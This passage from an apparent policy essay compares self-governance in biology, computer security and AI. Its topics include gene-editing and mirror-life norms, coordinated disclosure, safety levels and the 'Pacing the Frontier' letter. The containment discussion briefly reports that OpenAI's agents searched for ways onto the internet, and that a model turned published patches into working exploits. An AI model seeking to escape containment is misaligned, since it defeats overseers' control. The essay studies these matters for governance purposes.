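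Scientists condemned him within days. More than a hundred researchers in China signed a statement against the experiment. He defended it at an international gene-editing summit in Hong Kong, and the summit's organisers called it irresponsible and contrary to international norms. His university denied knowing about the work. It dismissed him in January 2019, after provincial investigators found that he had raised the money himself and forged an ethics approval. In December 2019 a court in Shenzhen sentenced him to three years in prison and fined him three million yuan for practising medicine illegally. The court also convicted two of his collaborators.

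He Jiankui's critics could cite rules that specifically covered what he had done, whereas Yannic Kilcher's critics had to appeal to general research ethics. *Trust in Science* compares the debate over gene editing with the one over recombinant DNA. In both, scientists talked informally, published a call to hold back from certain uses, and then held a larger conference. The organisers of the gene-editing conference, in December 2015, declared it irresponsible to edit embryos for pregnancy until researchers had resolved the safety questions and society broadly agreed. Chinese health rules had banned the genetic manipulation of embryos for reproduction since 2003. Older standards required informed consent and an honest ethics review.

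The international norm left some room for argument. In 2017 a committee of the US National Academies suggested that trials might one day be acceptable for serious diseases, under strict oversight and where parents had no reasonable alternative. He's experiment failed even this looser test, because doctors could already prevent a father from passing on HIV more simply, by washing the sperm before fertilisation.

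The case is good evidence that a norm existed, but that it was weak at preventing violations. Several American scientists knew about He's plans, and some urged him not to go ahead. None made the plans public before the girls were born, and there was no obvious authority to report them to. China's ban on editing embryos carried no serious penalty of its own, so prosecutors relied on a general law against practising medicine without a licence. In 2021, China made it a specific crime to implant a gene-edited human embryo.

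### Mirror life

Scientists tried to agree on a limit for mirror life research before anyone was able to cross it. Many of the molecules in living things can exist in two mirror-image forms, like a left and a right hand. Natural proteins are made from left-handed building blocks, and natural DNA contains right-handed sugars. A mirror bacterium would be made from the opposite forms.

In December 2024, 38 scientists warned in *Science* that nobody should create a mirror bacterium, whose molecules would be mirror images of those in natural bacteria. Immune systems recognise bacteria partly by the shape of their molecules, so they might not detect a mirror bacterium. The viruses and other predators that limit natural bacteria might not be able to attack it either. If it could find enough food, it might spread through people, animals and plants with little to stop it. The scientists thought that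 making one would take at least another decade, and that funders should refuse to support the work. They saw no need to stop research on individual mirror molecules, which could make longer-lasting drugs. Some of them had been trying to build mirror cells and gave up those plans.

Scientists discussed the warning at a conference at the Institut Pasteur in Paris in June 2025, and they still disagree about where research should stop. A mirror version of the ribosome, the part of a cell that makes proteins, would be useful for producing drugs but would also be a large step towards a mirror organism.

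The US government acted on the warning in July 2026, when a footnote to its policy added the creation of mirror organisms to the research it will not fund. The footnote does not mention ribosomes or other components, so a reviewer would have to decide whether a project to build such a component has a "substantial risk" of leading to a mirror organism. Like the rest of the policy, the ban does not cover privately funded research. According to 虎嗅网, no government has yet passed a law against mirror life, and scientists disagree about whether to ban it at this stage.

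The funding ban came 19 months after the warning, whereas the 2017 rules came six years after the H5N1 experiments. The ban was probably easier to agree on because few people had anything to lose. No company sells mirror bacteria, and hardly any laboratories were trying to make them. People will have more to lose from restraint if mirror ribosomes turn out to be profitable and the remaining steps to an organism get shorter.

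## What carries over from biology and other fields

Biologists have held back dangerous work several times before any law required it, and some people want AI researchers to do the same. Rob Reich, the Stanford philosopher who circulated the statement against GPT-4chan with Percy Liang, made this argument at a Stanford conference around 2022. According to The Bulwark's *How AI Is Being Transformed by ‘Foundation Models’*, he compared the field to a teenager who feels powerful but can't yet restrain every impulse. He thought researchers would have to police themselves until regulation was possible. Regulating now would be premature, he argued, because nobody had done enough ethical thinking to know what the rules should require, and any law would come too late because powerful systems would be in wide use long before it took effect.

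Reich's model was the way scientists responded to the gene-editing tool CRISPR. Jennifer Doudna, one of its inventors, had a nightmare in which Hitler got hold of it, and she began to organise her colleagues. As Reich told it, they agreed not to experiment on human embryos. Journals agreed not to publish papers by anyone who did, and scientific bodies promised to exclude those people from conferences.

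The gene-editing norm was narrower than that, since the 2015 conference objected to starting a pregnancy with an edited embryo but accepted laboratory research on embryos. When He Jiankui broke the norm, a court rather than his peers imposed the heaviest penalty. Neither point refutes Reich, who claimed only that self-policing could give lawmakers time to act. Whether self-policing can do that in AI depends on how closely the developers' situation resembles the biologists'.

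### Testing the comparison

The comparison with biology is weakest on money. Biology's rules became binding because NIH could take grants away from a whole university. The leading AI developers fund their research from sales and investment, so no agency has that power over them. The US government is a customer, but *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026) reports that the Pentagon spent only about $200 million in 2025 on bringing commercial AI into military and intelligence work. NIH similarly lacked power over Genentech and other firms that took up genetic engineering without its money. But those firms were entering a field led by universities, while self-funded companies do most of the advanced work in AI. Their investors may want faster releases, though a disaster would cost them money too. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn*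 (2026) mentions that Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public in November 2026.

Containment carries over only in part. A biologist can keep a dangerous organism in the laboratory and still learn from it, but a developer earns nothing from a model that nobody outside can use. Containment therefore matters mainly before release. Even then, a bacterium may leak through a faulty filter but doesn't look for one, whereas OpenAI's agents searched for ways onto the internet. AI's nearest equivalent to the weakened bacteria of the 1970s is a model without a dangerous ability. Moonshot tried to produce one by removing hacking material from its data. Hosted models have one advantage over microbes, because the developer can switch them off.

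Biologists couldn't measure the hazard in advance either. They began with estimates and relaxed the rules as they gained experience. Semafor's *The White House maintains a little obscurity for AI security* points out that aviation also became safe through decades of experience. The column adds that if AI could escape human control, it would be the first technology too dangerous to learn about from accidents. AI probably wouldn't be the first, since an engineered pandemic virus would also be too dangerous to learn about that way.

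AI testers can repeat an experiment thousands of times without infecting anyone, but according to *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI*, the field has no common way to identify when a model becomes dangerous. For cars, a US agency runs crash tests with dummies, publishes the data and sets standards, as Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026) explains. By contrast, the government's centre for testing AI has a budget of $10 million a year and has stopped publishing its research. In September the standards that the government used to evaluate new models were still confidential, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. Only some developers have seen those standards, so developers can hardly build a common norm around them.

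AI developers also have less time to agree on norms than biologists had. Few organisations can afford to repeat the newest work, but open models tend to match closed ones within about four to seven months. The moratorium on recombinant DNA lasted about seven months, which gave biologists time to hold a conference and agree on principles. A pause of the same length by the leading AI developers could use up their entire lead over open models. For mirror life, scientists think they have at least a decade before anyone could make a mirror bacterium.

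Only a handful of companies train the most capable AI models, whereas many laboratories could work with recombinant DNA, so a norm should be easier to maintain in AI. But according to InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026), Dario Amodei argued in November 2026 that one company backing out of its voluntary commitments is enough to endanger the public. The norm against creating gene-edited babies survived He Jiankui's breach because other scientists gained nothing by copying him. AI developers have a reason to copy a competitor, and both Anthropic and OpenAI have written policies that let them relax some precautions if a competitor goes ahead.

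Amodei's proposals roughly suggest how much restraint a company will risk alone. He wants the law to make developers wait 60 to 90 days before using a powerful new model to improve its successors, while Anthropic plans to try waiting 14 days.

### Mittelstadt's objections

Brent Mittelstadt, who studies the ethics of data and AI at Oxford, argued in *Principles Alone Cannot Guarantee Ethical AI* (2019) that AI researchers might not follow ethical principles even if they agreed on them. By then, at least 84 initiatives had published ethical principles for AI, and these had come to resemble the principles of medicine: respect people's autonomy, avoid harm, do good and be fair. Mittelstadt thought this agreement meant little because medicine has four supports for its principles that AI lacks.

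Doctors share an aim with their patients and have a duty to put patients' interests first, whereas AI developers work for companies whose interests may conflict with those of users and the public. This difference may not prevent a release norm, because laboratory biologists have no patients either. The Asilomar rules protected strangers, and biologists needed to agree only that they didn't want to start an epidemic. A release norm could likewise begin with outcomes that nobody wants. That approach works for catastrophes but not for privacy or fairness, where a company may profit from the harm.

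Doctors also learn what their colleagues expect of them from medicine's long professional history. AI developers come from many disciplines and have no comparable tradition. But a field can form a norm quickly. Recombinant DNA was only about two years old when its inventors agreed to pause some of the work, though they could turn to older institutions such as the National Academy of Sciences. AI researchers have universities and conferences, but much of the work now takes place in companies that depend on neither.

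Mittelstadt also objects that AI lacks medicine's proven methods for turning principles into decisions, such as clinical guidelines and hospital ethics committees. A developer who wants to be "fair" has to choose between definitions of fairness that can conflict, and the principle doesn't help with the choice. This objection has become somewhat weaker since 2019, because developers have used capability thresholds and safety cases to make decisions, and these are much more specific than "avoid harm". But they are not yet proven. Brundage et al. (2026) found that outsiders still lack reliable ways to judge whether developers' safety claims are accurate.

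Finally, Mittelstadt points out that doctors can lose their licences and patients can sue them, but AI developers have no licence to lose. Most research biologists have no licence either, and NIH disciplines them mainly through their institutions. Mittelstadt recommended paying more attention to organisations than to individual professionals, and he proposed licensing developers of high-risk systems. His objection therefore supports creating penalties but doesn't show that norms are useless.

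Lawsuits could help enforce norms for safe release. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance* argues that complying with federal rules shouldn't by itself protect a developer from claims under state law, and Amodei's proposal would also leave companies liable. But a court usually acts after the harm, and a victim may struggle to prove which model an attacker used or that it made a difference.

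### Coordinated disclosure in computer security

Computer security is a better guide than medicine in one respect, because its main norm grew up among private companies and independent researchers who had no common funder. The norm covers what someone should do after finding a flaw in another organisation's software. Publishing it at once helps attackers, but keeping quiet leaves users exposed to anyone else who finds it. Coordinated disclosure is a compromise, and it usually works as follows:

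1. The finder reports the flaw privately to the company that makes the software. If the company is hard to reach or several companies share the flaw, the finder can go through a coordinator, such as the CERT Coordination Center at Carnegie Mellon University.
2. The company reproduces the problem and works out which products it affects.
3. The finder sets or negotiates a deadline. Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for flaws in widely used software, has long allowed 90 days, and CERT's usual period is 45.
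4. The company writes and tests a correction, called a patch, while everyone involved keeps the flaw secret.
5. The company releases the patch with a public notice, and users install it.
6. The finder publishes the technical details, often after a further delay so that users can update.
7. If the company misses the deadline, the finder may publish anyway.

The last step gives companies a reason to follow the norm even though no regulator is involved. A company that ignores a report risks having its customers learn of the flaw before it has a patch. The finder can apply this pressure without any special authority. AI has nothing quite like this, because an outsider who publishes evidence that a model is dangerous may embarrass its developer but can't remove the danger.

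In *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (2020), Toby Shevlane and Allan Dafoe warned AI researchers against relying on this precedent. They argued that publication helps attackers more if they would not otherwise have obtained the knowledge and are able to use it, and helps defenders more if they can find a solution and spread it easily. Software defenders can often do both, since one patch can protect millions of computers.

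Misuse of AI often exploits people or institutions rather than software. A researcher who publishes a better method of imitating voices may alert the public to telephone fraud, but no software update can make people better at recognising a fake voice. Shevlane and Dafoe concluded that AI researchers shouldn't assume that openness favours defence, and should study fields besides computer security.

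Their warning predates models that are good at finding software flaws. With those models, defenders can again prevent harm by patching, so it makes sense to give them early access. Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview only to selected organisations, and Z.ai let security partners use GLM-5.3 for two weeks before it published the weights. Both arrangements resemble coordinated disclosure, except that defenders get early access to a model rather than early notice of a flaw.

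The resemblance is imperfect, because a patch fixes one flaw and a model can keep finding others. If a model found 2,000 serious flaws in a group of programs and their maintainers could fix 100 a week, about 700 would remain after 90 days. Publishing those on schedule would help attackers, but extending the deadline would reduce the pressure on slow companies. Z.ai's two weeks were less than a sixth of the 90 days that Project Zero usually allows for a single flaw.

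Models also make the period after a patch more dangerous. Firefox's published fixes revealed the flaws they repaired, and GLM-5.3 turned them into working attacks before users had the update. Software makers can respond by delivering updates faster, but this is much harder for hospital equipment than for a browser. Shevlane and Dafoe's argument therefore still holds for fraud, persuasion and biology, and for software that its owners update slowly. For well-maintained software, early access to a model may now help defenders more than secrecy would, as long as they get enough time to use it.

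### Biosafety levels and their imitations

Anthropic borrowed from biology most openly. In September 2023 it introduced AI Safety Levels (ASL), modelled loosely on biosafety levels. ASL-1 was for systems with no meaningful risk of catastrophe, such as a program that only plays chess. ASL-2 covered models that showed early signs of dangerous abilities but gave little practical help beyond what a search engine could provide. ASL-3 covered models that substantially increased the risk of catastrophic misuse or showed limited ability to act autonomously. Anthropic put off defining the higher levels.

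A biosafety level describes a laboratory's precautions. A separate scale, the risk group, ranks organisms by how seriously they harm people and whether treatments exist. A biosafety committee starts from the risk group and then considers the planned work, since a procedure that creates a fine spray may need stronger precautions. Anthropic's AI Safety Levels (ASLs) originally covered both what a model can do and the safeguards it needs. In October 2024 Anthropic separated the two, using capability thresholds for what a model can do and ASLs for the safeguards, which brought the system closer to biology's.

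In May 2025 Anthropic applied ASL-3 safeguards to its model Claude Opus 4 because it couldn't rule out that the model had reached the relevant threshold for weapons. Biologists often treat an unfamiliar organism with similar caution. But Anthropic has since dropped the rule that each level of capability requires a fixed set of safeguards, which was the most useful part of what it had borrowed from biology.

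*A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI*, an unsigned proposal that circulated in Washington in November 2026, would have government agencies create a common scale. It models the scale on biosafety levels and the Department of Energy's categories for nuclear facilities. The agencies would have six months to publish the levels, the safeguards for each and a plan for introducing them.

| Scale | What a level means | Evidence that assigns it | Who assigns or defines it |
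|---|---|---|---|
| Biosafety levels | The precautions a laboratory must take | The organism's record of causing disease, available treatments, and the planned work | The institution, with federal guidance |
| Nuclear hazard categories | How far the harm from an accident could reach | Mainly the type and quantity of radioactive material | The operator, with the department's approval |
| Anthropic's ASL after October 2024 | The safeguards a model needs | Capability tests and expert judgement | Anthropic |
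| The scale proposed in November 2026 | A model's hazard, with matching safeguards | Not yet specified, though the agencies would check the levels against real incidents | Standards, energy, defence, intelligence and health agencies |

The existing scales for biology and nuclear power work because the evidence behind them is fairly stable. Doctors have treated tuberculosis for generations, and a facility's staff can calculate how much plutonium they hold. A new AI model has no such history, and its measured abilities can rise when someone finds a better way to use it. Biology has the same difficulty with new organisms. Nobody knew how the altered H5N1 viruses would behave in humans, so scientists argued about what the results in ferrets implied. Developers face this kind of uncertainty whenever they choose safeguards for a frontier model.

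A single level could also hide important differences between hazards. Biosafety can use one scale because every level aims to stop organisms from escaping or infecting staff. The proposed AI scale would cover weapons of mass destruction, cyber attacks and loss of control, which call for different safeguards. For example, screening customers does little to stop a model from attacking other companies during a test. Separate ratings for each hazard, as in OpenAI's framework, would keep these differences visible.

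OpenAI has proposed shared limits based partly on perplexity, which would provide a number much as the nuclear categories do. An inspector can tell a lot about how much harm an accident could do from the quantity of plutonium in a building, but perplexity measures how well a model predicts text, which is only loosely related to any particular danger. Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI gave no figure for the first limit and no date, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI's chief scientist proposes industry limits on AI development*.

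A common scale would still be worth having. Developers set their own capability thresholds, so nobody can easily tell whether a model that one company classifies as dangerous would count as safe at another. Agreed levels would let outsiders make that comparison, even if the first version were crude.

### Foundation models for biology

Some foundation models are trained on DNA or protein sequences instead of text, and scientists use them to predict the effects of mutations or design new molecules. Many of the developers deciding whether to publish these models' weights are biologists at universities and non-profit institutes, so they already know the older rules on dangerous research.

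In March 2024, scientists who use AI to design proteins published voluntary commitments. More than 90 signed at first, and the number later passed 170. They agreed to assess the risks of their AI systems and to avoid research likely to do more harm than good. They also promised to buy synthetic DNA only from suppliers that screen orders for dangerous sequences. The commitments included no penalty for breaking them.

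The promise about DNA has had the most success. NIH's guidance of November 2026 will make a similar rule binding on the researchers it funds, just as NIH once adopted the principles from Asilomar. The promise to assess models has no such support. Epoch AI reported in 2025 that only about 3% of some 370 biological models had any safeguards. Many of the others were probably too weak or specialised to need them, so the figure doesn't show that 97% of developers were careless. But such a low figure would be unlikely if adding safeguards were a general norm.

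Leaving dangerous material out of the training data is one possible safeguard. In 2024 the US Department of Homeland Security recommended criteria for keeping some sensitive biological data out of public databases that AI developers could use, according to FedScoop's *DHS releases AI chemical safety recommendations, building off voluntary White House pledges*. The excluded data could include sequences linked to how microbes cause disease. The department also wanted the government to support more finely graded ways of releasing code and weights.

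The Arc Institute, a non-profit research organisation in California, and its partners took this approach with Evo 2, a large model of DNA that they released in February 2025. They published the weights, code and training data, but excluded from the training data viruses that infect eukaryotes, which include animals, plants and fungi. In 2024, EvolutionaryScale, a company that models proteins, had filtered viral data from the open version of its ESM3 model.

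Evo 2 performed poorly on the excluded viruses, as its developers intended. But outside researchers have reported that someone with the weights and suitable expertise can restore part of the missing ability. Exclusion probably still stops casual misuse, and being able to model a virus is far from being able to make one. Exclusion also makes the model less useful to people who study those viruses to develop vaccines.

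Screening DNA orders can protect against misuse of any model, because a person who designs something dangerous still has to make it. But models can weaken this defence. In 2025 a team led by Microsoft researchers reported in *Science* that AI tools could redesign hazardous proteins so that screening software often failed to recognise them. The team treated the problem as a security flaw. It told suppliers and officials in confidence, helped patch the software before publishing, and arranged for a biosecurity organisation to vet anyone who wanted the sensitive details.

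The patch caught many more of the redesigned sequences, but not all. The suppliers can keep improving their software as new methods appear, but only if customers can't take their orders to a supplier that doesn't screen.

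## Norms set by researchers, conferences and review boards

The rule about buying DNA only from suppliers that screen their orders began as a promise among scientists, and NIH later made it a requirement. Researchers working on foundation models have also tried to set norms themselves, through a review board, guidelines, ethics reviews and an open letter. They understand the technology and companies compete to hire them, but few can decide whether a company releases a frontier model.

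### A board to decide who may study a model

In May 2022 Liang and colleagues proposed a foundation models review board, which would consider outside researchers' requests to study developers' models. They were more concerned with how the community should decide on a release policy than with finding the right one.

The board would apply their four questions to each request. "What" could mean access to an existing model, for example through an API or its weights, or the means to build a new one, such as code, training data and computing power. "To whom" could mean colleagues the developer already trusts, people who apply after a public call, or everyone. The board was meant mainly for the applicants. It would decide "when" and "how" using their general conditions for widening access and maintaining a release.

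Suppose a university team suspects that a language model has memorised patients' medical records from its training data, and wants the weights to find out. Its request would go through five steps:

1. The developer posts a call for proposals. It names the model and the research it considers most urgent, including work on memorisation.
2. The team submits two or three pages. It describes what it found in a smaller model, asks for the weights and a computing budget, and explains how it will protect any records it recovers.
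3. The board's chairs assign the proposal to at least three reviewers, including the developer. One reviewer asks whether the team needs its own copy of the weights. The team agrees to work on the developer's servers instead, and the chairs recommend approval.
4. The developer makes the final decision. It can reject the board's advice, but the wider community will know that it did.
5. The developer gives the team the agreed access.

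The next team with a similar project could cite this decision. After a dozen such cases, researchers would expect access to the weights on the developer's servers for this kind of work, and a developer that refused would have to explain why. Liang and colleagues hoped that norms would emerge in this way, because people find it easier to weigh the risks and benefits of one request than of release in general. Case law develops similarly, but courts publish their reasons. Liang and colleagues favoured openness by default but left the board to decide whether to publish its proposals, reviews and decisions. If the board kept them confidential, later applicants would have little to cite.

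Developers probably would not have taken part without having the final word. This arrangement also meant that a developer could avoid the board by never posting a call. The board would have had no say over product launches, so a developer could have refused every researcher and still sold the same model to the public.

The board appears never to have started work, and Solaiman's survey nine months later found no other body doing its job. Meanwhile, Cohere, OpenAI and AI21 Labs had written joint practices for deploying language models. VentureBeat's *What development of LLM best practices from Cohere, OpenAI and AI21 Labs* reported that Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models, which had published the board proposal, was among their supporters.

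Developers continued to run their own access schemes. In February 2023 Meta offered the weights of its model LLaMA to academics and approved applicants case by case, but within about two weeks somebody had posted the weights publicly. Such a leak would have been much less likely if researchers had used the model on Meta's servers, as in the imagined case. In July Meta let almost anyone download Llama 2. Researchers who can download a good model need a board less, but those who want to study the best closed models still depend on the developer.

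A few chosen evaluators now get the fullest access to closed models. According to Punto Informatico's *Anthropic sceglie METR per la valutazione dei modelli Claude*, Anthropic agreed in autumn 2026 to give six METR employees access similar to that of its own risk assessment team. They can publish their analysis, but Anthropic can have certain kinds of confidential information redacted. Mowshowitz complains in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that developers have not delivered the full employee-like access they promised.

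### The Partnership on AI's guidelines

Partnership on AI is a non-profit that brings together companies, universities, campaign groups and media organisations. It began working on publication norms after the dispute over GPT-2, and in 2021 it made six recommendations. It asked researchers to disclose more in their papers and to treat discussion of possible harms as a normal part of their work. It advised heads of research groups to review those harms earlier in a project and to praise staff who identified them. It also recommended that conferences and journals consider potential harms in peer review and set up a separate process for risky papers. This advice could help people notice a dangerous result, but it didn't settle whether they should publish it.

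Partnership on AI's next attempt, *PAI’s Guidance for Safe Foundation Model Deployment* (2023), was closer to a release rule. Its 22 guidelines cover a model's life from early research to retirement. People from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft contributed, as did research institutes such as the Alan Turing Institute, according to a Partnership on AI press release (2023).

A website gives developers a list of minimum and recommended practices for the type of model and type of release they enter. The list has ten guidelines for an open music generator, for example, and all 22 for a frontier model with restricted access. Under the guidelines, developers of frontier models should release them in stages and restrict access until they have shown that their safeguards are adequate.

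Under one of the more unusual guidelines, developers would publish a "Pre-Systems Card" describing their planned tests before they develop a model. This could discourage selective reporting, because readers could compare the planned tests with the published results. Another guideline is that developers of open models should, where applicable, build in safety features that users can't easily remove. This is much harder to follow because users can fine-tune most safeguards away, so a developer would often have to argue that the guideline doesn't apply.

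*Guidance for Safe Foundation Model Deployment* (2024) adds advice for companies that adapt models, host them or build applications with them. This fills a gap, because a website such as Hugging Face can restrict a model even if its developer has ignored every guideline.

There is little evidence that developers have used the guidance. Senior figures from Meta and Microsoft praised it when it came out, but they had served on Partnership on AI's board and didn't commit their companies to following it. Partnership on AI planned to publish yearly examples of the guidance in practice, but the list of posts on its *Safe Foundation Model Deployment* page ends in November 2024. No developer appears to have reported publicly on its compliance. OECD's *Catalogue of Tools & Metrics for Trustworthy AI* lists the guidance, but that doesn't show that developers use it.

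Many developers follow some of the advice, such as testing models for dangerous abilities before release. But companies had promised the White House much the same thing three months before the guidance appeared, so the guidance may have described a practice that was already spreading.

### Ethics review before funding and publication

Reviewers have more influence when they can withhold something researchers want. Stanford's Ethics and Society Review, which began in 2020, can hold up grants. It considers risks to society, such as misuse of a finished system, while an ordinary ethics board considers risks to study participants.

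Applicants to participating grant programmes write a statement of these risks and how they will reduce them. A panel of staff and faculty from several disciplines reads it and may ask for changes, and the researchers can't receive the money until they complete the process. The panel can therefore influence a project while it is still easy to redesign, unlike the advisers who reviewed the H5N1 papers.

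Bernstein and colleagues, who helped to create the review, evaluated its first year in 2021. The panel had considered 41 proposals to a Stanford programme for AI research. It asked the applicants behind ten of the 35 smaller proposals to work further on their plans, and eventually cleared them all. The panel most often raised concerns about harm to minority groups, the choice of people to consult, dual use, and representation in the data.

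All the researchers who responded to a survey were willing to use the process again, and 58% felt that it had influenced the design of their project. The sample was small, so the true share could plausibly be anywhere from 37% to 77%. Researchers may also have been polite about a process run by their colleagues. Even at 37%, the review would have influenced more than a third of projects, though only among researchers who wanted Stanford's grants.

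The NeurIPS conference sets norms by controlling which papers it publishes. In 2020 it began requiring authors to include a statement on the broader impact of their work, and in 2021 it replaced the statement with a checklist. Technical reviewers can refer a paper to ethics reviewers, who advise the programme chairs. In 2020, ethics reviewers examined about a dozen of roughly 9,500 submissions, and the chairs rejected four papers on ethical grounds.

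Four rejections are fewer than one in 2,000 submissions. The process may still have worked, since most machine learning papers raise few ethical problems. Some researchers may also have changed their work or decided not to submit it, but the number of rejections can't show how many did. Srikumar et al. (2022), in *Advancing ethics review practices in AI research*, called for more study of what these reviews achieve and for conferences and journals to work together. Without such cooperation, researchers can send a paper rejected by one conference to another.

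The chairs' judgement about a paper's social effects is also easier to dispute than a breach of a specific promise, such as the one ICML's reviewers made about using language models. A conference can act only on submitted work, which is usually finished and often already online. It can refuse to publish a paper about a model but can't stop the developer from selling the model.

### Employees call for the ability to slow down

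In July 2026 people inside the companies turned to an open letter. *Pacing the Frontier* (2026) warns that developers may be close to automating AI research and that AI could then advance faster than people can understand or control it. It asks the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to "deliberately pace" this work. An early version had 1,171 signatories, and an updated version had 1,386.

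Some of the letter's signatories were company leaders, including Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI. Two non-profits, Guidelight AI Standards and Encode AI, helped to organise it, according to The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*.

The signatories asked for the ability to slow down, which is easier to support than an actual slowdown. Danny Sawyer of Google signed even though he thought deliberate pacing might do more harm than good, because he preferred having a plan to panicking in a crisis. Joshua Achiam of OpenAI didn't know what form the tools for slowing down should take. The number of signatures is therefore good evidence that the signatories are worried, but weaker evidence that they agree on what to do.

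John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI who now works at Thinking Machines, thought the letter would help create "common knowledge" that the companies might need to coordinate. The landlords lacked this kind of knowledge, since they were all willing to rent to unmarried couples but assumed that many others were not. Employees who privately wanted more caution could now see that over a thousand others in the industry took the idea seriously. That helps with the third test for a norm, a shared expectation, but the letter didn't state a rule that a developer could follow or break.

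### What the letter led to

In their first responses, OpenAI and Anthropic both supported the idea of pacing, while Meta declined to comment, according to Gold's *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (2026). Sam Altman of OpenAI suggested around the same time that developers might have to slow down. But according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), the attack on Hugging Face had shaken him, and OpenAI had disclosed its role in that attack only a week before the letter. It is therefore hard to separate the effect of the letter from that of the attack.

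Several proposals followed. In August, *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead et al., 2026) responded to the letter with tentative ideas for American rules on when developers may build AI above a specified level of capability. It argued that the United States could start alone, partly because Chinese developers would then have only less advanced American models to distil or steal. Ilya Sutskever, another co-founder of OpenAI, wrote in his comment on the letter that pacing works only if it is international. The disagreement depends on how much Chinese progress relies on American models. If Chinese developers can advance without them, a domestic limit would mainly reduce the American lead.

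In September, Amodei argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) for slowing down, partly because AI had accelerated drastically since about the summer. In November, Anthropic delayed its next frontier model and moved more than 100 employees from developing capabilities to alignment and security, according to La Nación's *Dario Amodei, de Anthropic, vuelve a proponer frenar el ritmo*. The same month, Jakub Pachocki, the OpenAI chief scientist who had signed the letter, proposed common limits on capability. A week later, OpenAI called on other leading developers to join it in promising never to build superintelligence in a way that gives up human control, according to Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026).

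These steps are more than most open letters achieve, but the people who took them already had the power to do so. The letter's direct request has had less success. Bloomberg's *OpenAI chief scientist urges industry limits on AI development* reports that Donald Trump has opposed broad restrictions on AI development. Leicht (2026), in *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, complained in November that nobody knew yet what pacing meant in practice. He thought the idea was easy to endorse, but any particular way of enforcing it was much harder to defend.

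### What researchers can enforce

Employees can sanction a developer by choosing to work elsewhere. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) describes asking new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's responsible practices had attracted them. He writes that after a few recruits did so, the other companies almost always became much more interested in those practices. A developer that ignores a norm could therefore lose talented staff, even if no regulator or conference has power over it.

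Amodei has a reason to favor this account, since it also justifies running a leading AI company. Mowshowitz worries that applicants may praise whichever practice they think Anthropic wants to hear about, giving other companies a false impression of what matters to recruits. The pressure also works only for practices that outsiders can see, and candidates may care more about pay or the chance to work on the best models.

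The people who build the models have a commercial interest in the rules, which is another reason not to leave the rules to them. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, questions whether the industry should police itself and points out that Anthropic was leading the race and preparing to sell shares when Amodei called for a slowdown. A rule written by the leading company may protect its lead, though that doesn't make Amodei's proposal wrong. Academics have less of a commercial interest, but many depend on companies for jobs or access to models.

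Even executives who agree with their staff may not be free to act together. Altman told employees in August that OpenAI might slow down and seek coordination with other laboratories. Free Press Journal's *Sam Altman Tells OpenAI Staff Company May Slow Cutting-Edge AI Development* noted that an industry-wide agreement could face challenges under antitrust law, which restricts deals between competitors. Employees can still pressure each company separately by refusing to work there. But that pressure depends on companies needing them, and companies will need them less if they succeed in automating AI research.

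## Norms set by industry bodies and auditors

Employees can pressure only their own company, and its rivals may make different concessions or none. The leading developers have therefore tried to agree on shared practices, first through a trade body and more recently through a plan for a private regulator. In September 2026, six companies also promised the White House that they would bring in outside auditors.

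### The Frontier Model Forum

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum, a member-funded non-profit, in July 2023. Amazon and Meta joined in 2024. The forum publishes papers on subjects such as red-teaming and safety frameworks. These papers mostly describe practices its members already agree on. The forum and several philanthropic organisations also set up a fund of more than $10 million for outside research on AI safety.

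In March 2025 the forum announced that all its members had signed an agreement to share information about flaws, threats and worrying capabilities in their models. The agreement is probably the forum's most useful product, because a developer that discovers a new way around its safeguards can warn the others before criminals try to use it on their models. But members decide what to share, and outsiders can't tell how much they have shared.

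Nothing the forum publishes binds its members. They don't have to adopt a particular capability threshold or let the forum inspect them. Four members have weakened or removed their commitments to pause, apparently without penalty from the forum. After three years of membership, OpenAI didn't know whether other laboratories applied standards comparable to its own, so the forum has done little to create the shared expectations that a norm needs.

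Elon Musk's xAI and Chinese developers such as DeepSeek don't belong to the forum, although TechCentral's *The plan to stop AI from breaking the world* describes xAI as the only major frontier laboratory outside it.

### From a federal body to a private one

Google DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, in *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, proposed something stronger in July 2026. He wanted the United States to set up a standards body modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which regulates American stockbrokers. AI companies would provide most of the money, and the board would include independent experts and people from the open-source community. The body would work like this:

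1. It chooses a set of benchmarks. Any model that scores above certain thresholds counts as a frontier model, whether it is open or closed and whatever country it comes from. Weaker models are exempt.
2. The developer voluntarily shares a frontier model for review up to 30 days before release.
3. The body tests the model for dangerous abilities in areas such as hacking and biology, and for signs of deception. Federal agencies and national laboratories help where national security is involved.
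4. It updates its tests, perhaps every quarter, and eventually writes its own secret ones so that developers can't train their models on the questions.
5. Once the tests have proved effective, developers have to pass them before they can deploy a frontier model in the United States.

Hassabis also thought the body could coordinate a slowdown among the leading laboratories if the danger became serious enough.

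*A FINRA for AI?* (Kahn, 2026) describes the review period in the second step as at least 30 days, but Hassabis wrote "up to 30 days". A company that handed over its model a week before launch would satisfy Hassabis's wording.

The chief executives of Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI welcomed the proposal within a day or so. Dario Amodei of Anthropic had argued in June for a federal agency, like the one that regulates aviation, with legal power to block unsafe models. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio saw the practical case for starting with a voluntary scheme, but he wanted independent audits of whether companies met the standards and a clear plan for making the scheme mandatory.

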